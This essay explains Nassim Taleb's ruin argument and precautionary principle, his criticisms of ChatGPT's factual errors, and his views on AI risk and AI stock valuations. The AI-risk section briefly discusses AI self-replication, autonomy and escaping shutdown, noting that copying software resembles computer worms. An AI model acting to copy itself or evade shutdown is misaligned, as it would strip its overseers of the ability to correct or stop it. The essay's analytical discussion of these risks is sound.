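# Nassim Taleb on AI risk, and how AI safety advocates use his ruin argument

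## Taleb's ruin argument and the conditions he sets for using it

Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a writer on risk and probability who traded options for about two decades, then turned to research and became a professor of risk engineering at New York University. He made his name with *The Black Swan* (2007), a book about rare, unforeseen events with extreme consequences. It is part of the *Incerto*, a five-volume series. Taleb writes on *Nassim Nicholas Taleb's Home Page* that its subjects include decision making "when we don't understand the world".

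Taleb makes his ruin argument in much of his work. By ruin he means a loss from which a person, an institution or a species cannot recover. He argues that a small risk of ruin, taken again and again, ends in ruin, so the usual cost-benefit analysis does not apply to it. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) made the argument a rule for public policy. Taleb later presented it to general readers in "The Logic of Risk Taking", a chapter of *Skin in the Game* (2018). It interests people who fear advanced AI because, if AI could end humanity, under this argument its developers would have to show that it is safe, however small the danger looked.

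### Ruin and repetition

Taleb and colleagues borrow the idea of ruin from the mathematics of insurance, where a ruin problem is one in which some outcome has a non-zero probability of causing an unrecoverable loss. A gambler can recover from losing half his money but not from losing all of it, because he can no longer bet. For a species, the equivalent is extinction. They describe ruin as an "absorbing barrier", a level at which a process stops for good. Danger alone does not make something a ruin problem. In New York Journal of Books, a reviewer of *Skin in the Game* contrasts jumping from a bench, which may even do you good, with jumping from the top of a skyscraper.

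The effect of repetition follows from school arithmetic. Let p be the probability of ruin in a single exposure, so that the chance of surviving it is 1 − p. To survive two exposures one has to survive the first and then the second, and if the two are independent the chance of doing both is (1 − p) × (1 − p). For n exposures at the same risk, the chance of survival is

(1 − p)^n

Since 1 − p is less than one, each further exposure shrinks the product, which approaches zero however small p is. The table shows this for a risk of 1% and for the 2014 paper's example, a risk of one in ten thousand.

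| Exposures | Chance of survival at p = 1% | Chance of survival at p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 37% |
| 50,000 | practically zero | 0.7% |

Making the risk per exposure a hundred times smaller only delays ruin: it takes a hundred times as many exposures on average. The average number of exposures until ruin is 1/p, where p is the risk per exposure, so it is 100 when p is 1% and 10,000 when p is 0.01%.

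Taleb and colleagues think that people miss this because they judge risks one at a time. A "one-off" gamble looks reasonable, the gambler survives it, and then the next one looks reasonable for the same reason. Taleb and colleagues argue that people should instead judge the habit of accepting such gambles, which ends in ruin with probability 1. They conclude that policy makers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as though it were bound to happen.

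Exposures to ruin can also accumulate across different activities. In his technical textbook *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) imagines someone who rides a motorcycle, smokes, flies his own propeller plane and joins the mafia. Each risk might seem acceptable on its own, but together they make an early death nearly certain. He proposes judging a practice by how much it reduces the life expectancy of whoever is exposed to it when it is repeated at its actual frequency.

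The formula assumes that the exposures continue indefinitely and that p stays constant. If the risk shrinks fast enough from one exposure to the next, ruin is not certain. The formula also doesn't rule out a gamble taken only once, since at p = 1% the person survives 99 times in 100. To rule out even a single gamble, Taleb and his co-authors need a further premise about how bad ruin is.

### Why the average gambler is a poor guide

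Taleb uses the idea of ergodicity to explain how trained economists could get repeated risk wrong. In his example, a hundred people go to a casino on the same day. If gambler number 28 goes broke, gambler number 29 is unaffected, and the average result of the hundred gives a good estimate of the casino's edge. But if one person goes on a hundred successive days and goes broke on day 28, he can't play on the remaining days, so the group's average doesn't describe what he can expect.

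A process is ergodic when the average of one case over a long time settles on the average over many parallel cases. The two averages can differ even when nobody hits zero. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) uses a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average over players is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But a player who has one win and one loss ends with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what he had, a fall of about 5% a round. After a hundred rounds, the average wealth of all players is about 130 times the stake, but the typical player has half a cent left of each dollar. About one player in seven gets the 56 wins needed to come out ahead, and the gains of those few account for the high average.

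Taleb credits the physicist Ole Peters with bringing this point into decision theory. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, Peters (2010) took up the old puzzle of why sensible people will pay very little to enter a lottery whose expected payout is infinite. Economists had explained this by supposing that extra money matters less to people the more they have. Peters resolved the puzzle without that assumption by calculating how the lottery performs for one player over time. Taleb wants the same correction applied to psychologists who find that people "overreact" to small risks, because they test people on a single gamble when people face a long series of them in life. He advises ignoring a group's average result if it does not hold for one person over time.

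### Why the cost of ruin counts as infinite

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the analyst multiplies each possible gain and harm by its probability and compares the totals. A one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-dollar loss counts as a million-dollar loss, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. Taleb and colleagues accept this method when the harm is limited. They reject it for ruin because they measure harm as the total destruction over time, and destruction that lasts forever adds up to infinity. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero, however small, is still infinity, while the benefits remain finite.

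They also support this result by arguing that destroying all of humanity would be much more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the survivors of a partial disaster still have a future. As the destruction approaches 100%, they argue, the harm grows without limit.

All that then matters about p is whether it is zero. Even someone whose best guess is zero, but who admits that the guess might be wrong, gets an infinite expected harm. Taleb and his co-authors therefore hold that the only strategy left is to refrain from the action or change it until ruin is no longer a possible outcome. This is the part of the argument that applies to a gamble taken only once.

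The infinite cost assigned to ruin is also the part of the argument that most needs limits. If every option, including doing nothing, carries a tiny chance of extinction, then every option has an infinite expected cost and the method cannot rank them. Taleb and colleagues call the cost "effectively infinite", and they avoid this problem by treating some risks as zero for practical purposes. They reason that ordinary natural variation cannot carry much risk of ending life on earth, because the earth has come through trillions of such variations over three billion years, a record that new technologies deployed across the whole planet lack.

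When both options are dangerous, Taleb goes back to comparing their risks. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson*, that he first wanted to wait and see about the COVID-19 vaccines but accepted them after about a billion doses. He reasoned that any serious effect would have begun to show by then, and that the disease was plainly the larger risk.

An individual's ruin also does not count as an infinite loss under the argument. Everyone dies eventually, so a person who gambles with their own life risks a finite number of years. Families outlast their members, societies outlast families, and all of them depend on the ecosystem, so ruin at each higher level would cut off a longer future. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Norman made this distinction in a January 2020 note on the coming pandemic, quoted in Policy Punchline's *Helpful Probability Frameworks and Misconceptions*.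 They wrote that individuals with a limited life expectancy may take repeated risks, but "ruin exposures must never be taken at the systemic and collective level."

### Fat tails, and the neighbour's swimming pool

Taleb identifies activities that could ruin a whole society by looking at how their harms add up. In thin-tailed domains, which he calls Mediocristan, no single event changes the total much. No human being weighs as much as ten average adults, and no single day will account for 99% of a year's heart attacks. A few extreme events dominate the total in fat-tailed domains, which he calls Extremistan. Wealth is an example, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion people.

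The formal version, in an appendix to the 2014 paper, compares the sum of many observations with the largest observation among them. In a fat-tailed domain, the probability that the sum exceeds some very high level is nearly the same as the probability that the largest observation alone exceeds it, so an enormous total is almost always due to a single event. Taleb's textbook illustrates fat tails with an invented distribution of wealth: one person in 250 has more than $2 million, one in 1,000 more than $4 million, and one in 4,000 more than $8 million. Each doubling of wealth divides the number of people by four, and the pattern continues without limit.

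Fat tails arise when events are connected. Independent accidents average out, but when one accident makes the next more likely, a small shock can spread through the whole system. Taleb and colleagues interpret the 2008 financial crash this way, arguing that the banks had become dependent on one another and that this was not visible in years of calm data. Taleb told the podcaster Joseph Walker that knowledge of a mechanism can sometimes rule out fat tails, since biology and physics limit a quantity such as height; contagion has no comparable built-in limit.

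His best-known illustration comes from the first weeks of COVID-19. When the virus had killed fewer than 1,000 Americans, commentators were pointing out that about 3,000 drown in swimming pools every year, and nobody proposed closing the pools. Taleb answered, as he retold it to Ferriss, that if he drowns in his pool, his neighbour is no more likely to drown, but if he dies of COVID, his neighbour is more likely to die of it too.

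The comparison with pools fails for the population because a contagious disease can multiply, while drownings stay about the same from year to year. It may have been correct for one person over one short period. Taleb made the same complaint during the Ebola outbreak of 2014, in an interview for Business Insider's *Nassim Taleb*, when infections were doubling about every 20 days. At that pace, one case becomes about a thousand in 200 days. Taleb also draws the moral point that a choice that looks rational by a person's private odds can do systemic harm, and eventually harm him too, because a person who catches the disease can cause more deaths than his own.

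### When precaution applies

Taleb and colleagues hold that nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe global harm to public health or the environment without scientific near-certainty that it is safe. They place the burden of proof on those who propose the action. An earlier version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration, an international statement on environment and development, said that a lack of full certainty was no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The 2014 version is much stricter because it forbids the action outright and does not consider cost-effectiveness.

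Taleb's ruin argument applies only when the harm is systemic (able to reach all of humanity or the biosphere), irreversible, and able to spread from where it starts. Taleb and his co-authors sort exposures by two tests and reserve precaution for one of the four resulting categories.

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Precaution |

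Using this table doesn't require estimating a probability. Taleb and colleagues think scientists can often establish whether harm could spread through a system by studying how its parts connect, even when they can't say what the harm would be or how likely it is. A clean record is weak evidence of safety, which they illustrate with a gun that has not yet gone off in Russian roulette. By the survival formula, an activity with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin in each trial would get through a thousand trials without incident about 90% of the time. Waiting for evidence of harm is even worse, because that evidence would come only once ruin had happened.

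Taleb demands "evidence of no harm" when survival is at stake, whereas regulators commonly look for evidence of harm. He explains this asymmetry to lay audiences with the example of an airline that is uncertain about its pilot's skills. Passengers would get off the plane without asking for proof that the pilot is bad, and the more they doubted him, the faster they would leave.

Taleb and his co-authors call their principle "non-naive" because they mean it to leave most risks alone. Taleb complained to Ferriss that people had been invoking precaution "for nothing". The 2014 paper spends several pages on risks the principle does not cover. It excludes crossing the road because one pedestrian's death does not cause others. It also excludes vaccines, because they pose no systemic risk, and antibiotics, as long as their use stays limited. Small amounts of pollution are excluded too, because harm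 rises faster than the dose and a system can recover from a little of it. Taleb and his co-authors think even the early case against cigarettes, though sound, was only one consideration among others. They say progress has always come from tinkering in which mistakes stay small enough to learn from.

Where the rule does apply, they mostly recommend abstention. They want policy makers to stop the dangerous activity or put up barriers that keep a failure local. They distrust active countermeasures, which may introduce systemic risks of their own.

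Taleb and colleagues work through two examples, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They would judge nuclear power by ordinary cost-benefit analysis as long as its scale keeps any accident local, and would invoke precaution only if it were used in large quantities. They apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops because modified genes can spread to wild plants and cannot then be recalled, and because farmers grow the same few crops over vast areas.

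Both verdicts have been challenged. Rupert Read, a philosopher and the second author of *The Precautionary Principle*, disputes its treatment of nuclear power, according to the journalist Scott Patterson, who spoke to Ferriss alongside Taleb. On crops, *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category* (2015), published by Genetic Literacy Project, accuses Taleb and his coauthors of misunderstanding genetic modification and points out that their paper had not been peer reviewed. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues list the paper as "under revision" on their project page.

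The 2014 paper answers biologists who object that its authors are not biologists by saying that analysing a long run of roulette bets takes a probabilist, not a carpenter. That is right about the bets, but the probabilist can see the pockets on the wheel. Asking whether a modified crop could bring down the world's food supply is like asking what pockets the wheel has, and only someone who knows about crops can answer that.

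## Taleb's statements on what language models can do

Whether AI could cause ruin depends on what it can do, and Taleb has commented on its abilities since early 2023. Nearly all his remarks concern language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, and most concern ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. He made many of them in short posts on X (formerly Twitter), and news sites reported some of these posts only in paraphrase.

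### 2023: wars, references and a bicycle map

In February 2023 Taleb objected to ChatGPT's answer on whether wars are fat-tailed. He accused it of "verbalism", by which he means using words without a fixed meaning. Someone can write pages about "risk" or "violence" while the meaning of those words changes from one sentence to the next, leaving readers with no definite claim to check.

War makes a good test because "fat-tailed" has an exact definition and because Taleb had studied the question with the statistician Pasquale Cirillo. In *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, a 2024 interview, he told Walker that death counts for wars are unreliable. For Algeria's war, the French counted 280,000 dead and the Algerians 1 million. He and Cirillo therefore generated 150,000 alternative histories, picking figures between the low and high estimates for each war. They measured how quickly wars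 become rarer as the death toll rises and got the same result in every history.

They also estimated the average wait for a war with more than 10 million deaths at a little over a century. The waits are irregular, and a long gap doesn't make the next such war any more or less likely. If the average wait is 100 years, a gap of 80 years or more will occur about 45% of the time, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is poor evidence that violence has declined. An essay that called wars fat-tailed and then cited the peace since 1945 as proof of progress would be ignoring what the term implies.

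His other early complaints were about plain errors. Benzinga's *'Black Swan' Author Doesn't Want You To Write Your Research Paper With ChatGPT* reports that in July 2023 he posted a faulty reference to a Scottish geneticist, produced by the paid version of ChatGPT, and warned against relying on the chatbot for serious research. Benzinga's *'Black Swan' Author Gives Up On OpenAI's ChatGPT In Frustration* reports that he also lost his temper when ChatGPT kept giving him wrong links for a map from the Atlanta Bicycle Coalition. He complained of its "absence of wit" and calmed down only when it apologized. He kept using ChatGPT, although the headline quotes him as saying "I am done with it".

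### 2024: errors that only an expert can catch

On 18 February 2024 Taleb posted a "verdict on ChatGPT", which Benzinga (2024) reproduced in full. "It is ONLY useable if you know the subject very, very well", he wrote, because it makes mistakes "that only a connoisseur can detect". His example was the word "bar", Aramaic for "son", which ChatGPT had explained as a shift in Yiddish pronunciation. That explanation sounds plausible enough that a reader who knows no Aramaic would have little reason to doubt it.

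He ended the post by asking, "So if you must know the subject, why use ChatGPT?" The dilemma is that people who need ChatGPT's answers can't tell which ones are wrong, and anyone who knows the subject well enough to catch the errors has less need to ask.

Some of those who replied accepted his premise but rejected his conclusion. One compared ChatGPT to a personal assistant who isn't the smartest on the planet but whose work you can correct, and said this worked very well for programming. Another called it a "smart typewriter", where the user supplies the facts and context and then asks for edits. Both assumed that an expert can check a draft in less time than it takes to write one. A third agreed with Taleb, saying that mistakes in his own work carried stiff legal penalties and that language models were far too risky for it.

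Even in his most dismissive post, Taleb allowed that ChatGPT suited some tasks. He wrote that he used it to write condolence letters, and that it made up quotations and sayings. A condolence letter needs few facts, so ChatGPT is less likely to invent a detail, and readers expect familiar phrases, so an unoriginal sentence does no harm.

In June 2024, Taleb asked ChatGPT for the Latin name of Saint Sassine, an early Christian martyr. He rejected each name it offered, and each time it produced another. *"Black Swan" Author Nassim Taleb Issues Crucial ChatGPT Warning* (2024), a report by the cryptocurrency news site U.Today, describes his screenshot and paraphrases his comment. He complained that ChatGPT produces nonsense when it lacks the answer, which goes a little further than the February verdict. ChatGPT did not warn him that it had run out of answers, as a person usually would, and he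 could reject the names only because he knew enough to see that they were wrong.

U.Today's *'Black Swan' Author Taleb Blasts ChatGPT's Fundamental AI Mechanism* (2024) reports that Taleb largely repeated his criticism later that month. Despite its headline, the article reports no new argument about how the model works. Some people answered that ChatGPT is only a text generator, and Taleb would probably have agreed. Others asked why he never criticised Microsoft's Copilot, and he didn't reply.

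### Why he thinks the design works against insight

In the 2024 interview, Walker observed that language models had produced no original scientific insights and suggested that this might be because they were "fundamentally Gaussian", meaning thin-tailed. Taleb said this was not the reason and gave his account of the mechanism. He credited his understanding to Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur who had written a short book on how ChatGPT works.

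A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. It repeats this until the answer is complete. Taleb calls the procedure "probability matching", a term from psychology. If one outcome occurs 60% of the time and another 40%, someone who always bets on the more common outcome will be right 60% of the time, while someone who matches the probabilities, betting on it 60% of the time and on the other 40%, will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Psychologists have treated matching as an error, but Taleb defends it in people and animals, arguing that spreading bets this way can work well over the long run. Matching is why a language model can give different answers to the same question.

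The probabilities also describe which words tend to occur together, and these may not be the words that state the facts. To expose the difference, Taleb asked ChatGPT whom a diplomat named Carathéodory had represented at the Congress of Berlin, the 1878 conference that followed a war between Russia and the Ottoman Empire. ChatGPT answered that he was the foreign minister of Greece, but he represented the Ottomans. A Greek name most often goes with Greece, and Carathéodory was an exception.

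Taleb then extended the point from facts to ideas. ChatGPT, he said, is designed to tell you "what makes sense based on current information", whereas a new idea is usually one that other people have not found sensible. He compared this to starting a business, where if a plan makes obvious sense, somebody has already tried it, so there is little money left in it. Universa, the investment firm he advises, has a similar saying about options (contracts that pay off if a price moves far enough), which is that you shouldn't buy one if you have a reason to, because other people will have the same reason. He concluded that expecting genuine insights from ChatGPT is "exactly in reverse of the way it was modelled".

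The argument works only if someone has already thought of everything that makes sense on current information. This is most plausible in markets, where thousands of competitors search the same information for the same profits. It is less plausible in mathematics, where a theorem can follow from known results for decades before anyone proves it.

Taleb did allow, however, that a language model could produce something original by accident, against the purpose of its design. Because the program draws words at random, he reasoned, it might one day make a mistake that turns out to be an insight. He imagined a modified ChatGPT that would say only things that make no sense, and thought that it "would hit one day". This fits his view that progress comes from tinkering.

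Taleb still thought the technology was useful, and told Walker that there were many things it could do "that helps". But he also said that he might use people's reactions to AI as an intelligence test, which anyone who was surprised would fail.

### March 2025: the problem of induction

At the start of March 2025, Taleb posted on X about language models and the problem of induction, the philosophical difficulty of getting from past cases to a general rule. The next swan may be black however many white ones people have seen, and *The Black Swan* takes its title from this example. The problem clearly applies to language models, since they learn from text that people have already written.

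His work on rare events suggests how the difficulty would apply. He pointed out to Walker that a sample of 30 observations can't be expected to include an event that happens less than 1% of the time. If an event has a 1% probability, the chance that none of the 30 observations includes it is 0.99^30, or about 74%. In a fat-tailed domain, that missing event may account for most of the total.

A hypothetical town loses $1 million to floods in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. Its true average loss is about $11 million a year, but a 30-year record will probably not include the $1 billion flood and will then show an average of $1 million. Taleb calls the true average, which includes events that have not yet appeared in the record, the "shadow mean". For wars, he estimates that it is about three times the average in the historical record.

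Adding more text doesn't necessarily solve this, because a million articles about the same 30 years of floods still cover only 30 years. Past text can show what usually happens, and a record of even one enormous event can show that such events are possible. But the absence of an enormous event so far doesn't show that a domain is safe, so Taleb wants to understand the mechanism before he rules out extremes.

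The problem of induction limits what people can learn by counting past events as much as it limits what machines can learn that way. But language models also learn from text that explains mechanisms and warns about rare events, including Taleb's own books. How much the problem limits a model therefore depends on whether the model can reason from these explanations or only repeats the usual opinion. According to Taleb's 2024 account of ChatGPT, it would repeat the usual opinion.

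### Summer 2025 and after

By the summer of 2025 Taleb was saying more about how people could use AI. In July he gave advice on working alongside it. In August, according to U.Today's *Stunning AI Prediction Comes From 'The Black Swan' Author Nassim Taleb* (2025), he wrote that it could disrupt medical education by helping people who teach themselves medicine study far more efficiently. The short report quotes only one phrase of his on the matter, that AI "remains more educational than operational". U.Today took him to mean that AI could not yet replace doctors. It added, without quoting him, that he had hinted AI might do so in future.

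The remark is hard to reconcile with his verdict of February 2024. Somebody learning medicine alone is not a connoisseur and, by Taleb's earlier reasoning, could not spot the mistakes. The kind of knowledge involved may explain the difference. A beginner in medicine mostly wants the established view, which Taleb thinks a language model reflects. He expects it to fail on unusual points, such as an Ottoman diplomat with a Greek name. The distinction between "educational" and "operational" also helps, because a student can still correct a false belief from a textbook or an examination, whereas a doctor who acts on one may harm a patient.

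By April 2026 he had also posted that AI was reducing traffic to Wikipedia, even on mathematical topics whose content is stable. The remark doesn't show whether he thinks people get better answers from AI.

Taleb's interviews in 2026 were mainly about money. *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility* (Kniazhevich, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg in February that "someone will make a lot of money in AI", though not necessarily today's leading companies. He spoke to Bloomberg Television again at the Greenwich Economic Forum, an investment conference. *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian account published that October, says that nobody can predict exactly which innovations will make AI "truly effective". If those were his words, he still thought that AI had some way to go. But the account is loose,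 and the phrase may be as much the writer's as Taleb's. It names a computer pioneer "Sir Clive Osborn", apparently a blend of Clive Sinclair and Adam Osborne.

### Three claims, and how far his view changed

Taleb makes three claims about language models that he seldom separates: they are unreliable, they can't produce original thought except by accident, and they are useful to people who already know the subject. Each could be true without the others. For example, a reference book can be reliable and contain nothing original, and an unreliable assistant can be useful to an employer who checks the work.

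The examples he posted in 2023 and 2024 almost entirely concern reliability. They come from versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced, and a later version could get the Aramaic word and the Ottoman diplomat right without weakening his argument about originality. If, as he argues, a language model can produce new ideas only through lucky mistakes, then a model that makes fewer mistakes should also produce fewer new ideas.

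Taleb seems to have changed his mind most about who can use the models. In February 2024 he thought only people who knew a subject "very, very well" could use them, and he asked why even they would bother. Eighteen months later he expected the models to help people who were still learning a subject. The change is modest, since he had already found ChatGPT useful for writing letters, and the only evidence for it is one short news report. He also became less scathing about the models' reliability, but he didn't withdraw his earlier criticism, and calling AI "more educational than operational" still implies that people should check its answers before acting on them.

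His claim about originality is the hardest to test because he allows for accidents, so one discovery by a language model would not refute it. A steady run of discoveries would be much harder to attribute to luck, particularly if the model could also give a sound argument for each.

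## Taleb's statements on the dangers of AI

Taleb has said much more about the danger AI stocks pose to investors than about any danger AI poses to humanity. He spoke most clearly about the danger to humanity in September 2024, when Walker asked him how the precautionary principle applied to AI. Taleb replied that he saw no reason to stop AI and that "we have bigger problems to worry about", though he also said what would make him start worrying.

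### Why he would not apply precaution to AI

Walker began with a common objection to precaution, that people can imagine almost any risk spreading through the whole system, and governments can't prepare for all of them. Taleb answered that his version covers only "some classes of engineering" whose effects are irreversible and very uncertain. His example was Mao's campaign to rid China of sparrows. After people killed the sparrows, the insects they had eaten multiplied, and Taleb blames this for the famine that followed. Historians give the famine other causes as well, but the example shows that he means interference with nature on a huge scale by people who don't understand it.

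He also objects to planting genetically modified crops in the open, but not to studying them in a laboratory. "You can't stop research," he said. Applied to AI, this distinction between research and release would let a company build a more capable model and leave the question of safety until it wanted to release it. That may be good enough for seeds, which are fairly easy to keep in a greenhouse, but it is less reassuring for advanced AI, which people fear could act on the outside world while its developers were still testing it.

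Walker agreed that the AI of 2024 did not call for precaution. He was asking about recursive self-improvement, a later stage in which AI does the research needed to build better AI, which then does the same. Taleb first considered robots, and called the idea of them multiplying until they took over the world "a stretch of the imagination" since, he said, a robot couldn't climb stairs. Some robots on sale at the time could, and Walker pointed out that most people who worry about AI don't see robotics as the obstacle. Taleb then said he understood the worry to be about AI becoming autonomous. He doubted that too, because people can shut down a computer and AI would have to go through "so many steps" before it resembled a colony of living things.

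These were off-the-cuff remarks, but they match the conditions for precaution in the 2014 paper. If machines can't reproduce, the harm doesn't spread. If people can switch them off, the harm is reversible, and if AI stays inside the computer, the harm can't reach all of humanity. These arguments are more convincing for a program that runs on one machine than for one that can copy itself. Computer worms have spread between computers since the 1980s, and switching off one infected computer doesn't stop the others.

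Walker tried once more, arguing that an AI able to make itself smarter would find problems such as robotics much easier. Taleb wanted to "see if it can do that" and said that if it could, that would be the time to worry and to impose constraints. "You can't put constraints ahead of time on research," he said. Later in the interview he added, "Once AI starts multiplying, let me know", explaining that fat tails were his specialty.

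Taleb would take up the question if AI began to reproduce, act autonomously or automate AI research. He didn't say how much of any of these would be enough, or whether people would still have time to impose constraints after seeing it happen. His answer also amounts to rejecting any pause on research for now, although he didn't mention the pause campaigners.

Taleb thought that people fear AI because it surprises them, and he found it "very strange" that people who had failed to understand the threat from genetically modified crops were now obsessing over AI. Surprise may explain some people's fear, but a surprising technology can also be dangerous.

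Taleb gave no probability of catastrophe. Many people in the AI debate do give one, which they call P(doom), but he distrusts yes-or-no forecasts. He told Walker that asking whether there will be a war is of little use when the war could kill two people or 600,000. He made an exception for elections, which have a yes-or-no result. Human extinction is more like an election than a war, because it either happens or doesn't, so his usual objection wouldn't apply to a forecast of it. He could still object that nobody has the data to estimate its probability.

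### Open letters and the events of 2026

Three public appeals gave prominent people a chance to take a position on AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes two from 2023: a March open letter that asked AI laboratories for a pause, and a one-sentence statement in May that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) covers an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

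Whether Taleb signed any of the three is unconfirmed. It would be surprising if he had signed the 2023 pause letter, since he told Walker a year and a half later that nobody can put constraints on research in advance. Signing the extinction statement would be more consistent with that interview, because someone can want more attention paid to a risk without wanting research to stop. If he signed none of them, that would show very little, because most people never sign such letters, for many different reasons.

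Taleb has made no known comment on the AI incidents of July to October 2026 or on the calls for a slowdown in those months. News sites report only some of his posts on X, so they may have missed a relevant one.

The October 2026 talk that InternetUA reported was about investing. The Ukrainian account includes a warning that every technological breakthrough hides a threat, because the technology becomes a danger to its own creators. In context, the danger is that an inventor will lose the market to somebody else, though the line could be mistaken for a warning about AI itself. The examples given are Apple, which founded the market for personal computers and later came close to bankruptcy, and IBM, which took the lead from Apple and then had a deep crisis.

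### The dangers he ranked first in 2023

Ferriss published his interview with Taleb and Patterson on 8 September 2023, a few months after the extinction statement listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Taleb explained precaution at length but never mentioned AI as a risk that might call for it.

Taleb offered a way to recognise a fat-tailed danger. If someone returned from Mars, having had no news from Earth, and heard that a billion people had died, Ebola would be a more likely cause than car accidents, whereas a car accident would be more likely if the news were only that a man called Joe Smith had died that day. Taleb advises working backwards from the enormous loss to whatever could have caused it, and guarding against that. By this standard he ranked pandemics first and wars a "close second". Ferriss asked whether such a ranking could decide where to apply the precautionary principle,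 and Taleb agreed that it could.

The conversation also covered climate change, genetically modified crops, nuclear power, vaccines, banks and supply chains. Patterson, who was there to discuss his book on traders and crises, talked about the "polycrisis", a term for several global crises that make each other worse. He listed pandemics, economic instability, financial crises and climate change, but not AI.

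Language models came up once. Someone had told Taleb about investing in a language model startup and expected to be able to sell it in a little over two years. Taleb called this "a trap". He objected to a business model in which investors earn their money from the next buyer instead of from customers, not to anything language models can do. He made the same complaint about Twitter. Towards the end, Ferriss asked whether they had missed any ideas, and Taleb chose convexity, his term for gains or losses that accelerate as a change gets bigger.

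How much this silence shows depends on how likely Taleb would have been to mention AI if he had been worried about it. Suppose someone thought before the interview that there was a 50% chance he was seriously worried. Suppose also that a worried Taleb would have left AI out half the time, and an unworried one 95% of the time. The silence should then lower that person's estimate from 50% to about 34%. These figures are invented, but any reasonable ones would give a similarly modest shift.

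Taleb might have left AI out even if he was worried about it, because nobody asked him about it and his ranking relied on history. He had studied the records of deaths in wars and pandemics and could compare their tails, but AI had no such record. A ranking based on past deaths will omit any new danger, however serious. The Mars question has the same weakness, because people answer it by thinking of things that have already killed a lot of people.

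The interview with Walker a year later is better evidence, because Taleb had to answer the question. His answer makes it likely that he left AI out in 2023 because he didn't consider it a priority.

### His warnings about AI stocks

In October 2024 Taleb told Bloomberg Television that markets were more vulnerable than they had been in the past 20 to 30 years, a period that includes the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis, according to a summary by investingLive. He thought the companies leading in AI might lose their lead, as early internet firms had. The summary's example is AltaVista, a popular search engine of the 1990s that lost its users to Google.

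Three months later, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell by 17% in a day. Investors had learned that DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, could develop advanced AI at much lower cost, and they feared that demand for Nvidia's chips would drop. The fall wiped $589 billion off Nvidia's value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered, and Fortune (2025) reports that the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%. Taleb told Basak (2025), in *Black Swan's Taleb says Nvidia rout is hint of what's coming*, that Nvidia's fall was "the beginning" and that future falls could be two or even three times as big. He complained that investors had bid up AI companies without knowing how the technology works, and that they had believed a single story, that Nvidia's shares would keep rising.

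The table shows what such falls would mean for Nvidia's shareholders, starting from the company's value of roughly $3.5 trillion before the drop. The percentage gain needed to recover grows faster than the percentage loss.

| Fall in the share price | Value lost | Rise needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (January 2025) | $589 billion | 20% |
| 34% (twice as big) | $1.2 trillion | 52% |
| 51% (three times as big) | $1.8 trillion | 104% |
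| 100% | $3.5 trillion | No rise is enough |

In February 2026 Taleb told Kniazhevich that some software companies were likely to go bankrupt, citing unstable technology, intense competition and geopolitics. He also worried about the wider market, which owed much of its recent gains to a small group of AI-linked stocks and would be exposed if they faltered. "The risk is not a small correction," he said. "It's a large drawdown."

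By October 2026, Taleb was arguing that pioneers rarely profit. InternetUA reported that he criticised "naive investors" who reason that if AI will change the world, shares in the companies developing it must pay off. Airlines, cars and the early web changed the world, but many of their first investors lost money. Most of the companies that built the first web browsers went bankrupt.

None of these warnings came with a date, so it is hard to tell whether any was wrong. Basak recalls that Taleb said in early 2023 that many investors weren't ready for higher interest rates, and that American stocks then rose almost 50% in two years. Taleb would reply that he wasn't telling anyone to sell. He and Universa advise people to stay in the market and spend a little on protection, and in February 2026 he thought the rally might well continue for a while.

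He also explained to Walker that someone can expect a rise and still bet on a fall. If a stock has a 90% chance of gaining 1% and a 10% chance of losing 20%, it will probably go up, but on average it loses 1.1%. The argument is sound, but it applies only if the rare fall is large or likely enough to outweigh the usual gains, and each year of gains is some evidence that it isn't.

Taleb also has a financial interest, since Universa sells protection against crashes. He spoke to Kniazhevich at an event Universa hosted. This helps explain why reporters hear from him so often about AI stocks, though it doesn't make him wrong about them.

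### Why a crash in AI stocks is a different risk

A tail risk is the risk of a rare, extreme event. A crash in AI stocks and a catastrophe caused by AI systems would both be such events, but they count very differently in the ruin argument. In a stock crash, shareholders who had borrowed heavily could lose everything, which would be ruin for them, but other people could still start new companies, as they did after the dot-com crash. A crash could also spread through the banks and do much wider damage, as in 2008, but the world recovered even from that crisis.

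Investors can also buy insurance. Universa uses put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price even if the market has fallen far below it. Patterson told Ferriss that Universa bought one for $2 in the summer of 2008 and sold it for $60 after the crash. Someone who had put $1 into such options and $99 into stocks that fell by 30% would have received $30 from the options and ended with just over $99. Nobody can buy this kind of protection against human extinction, because there would be no one left to pay out or collect.

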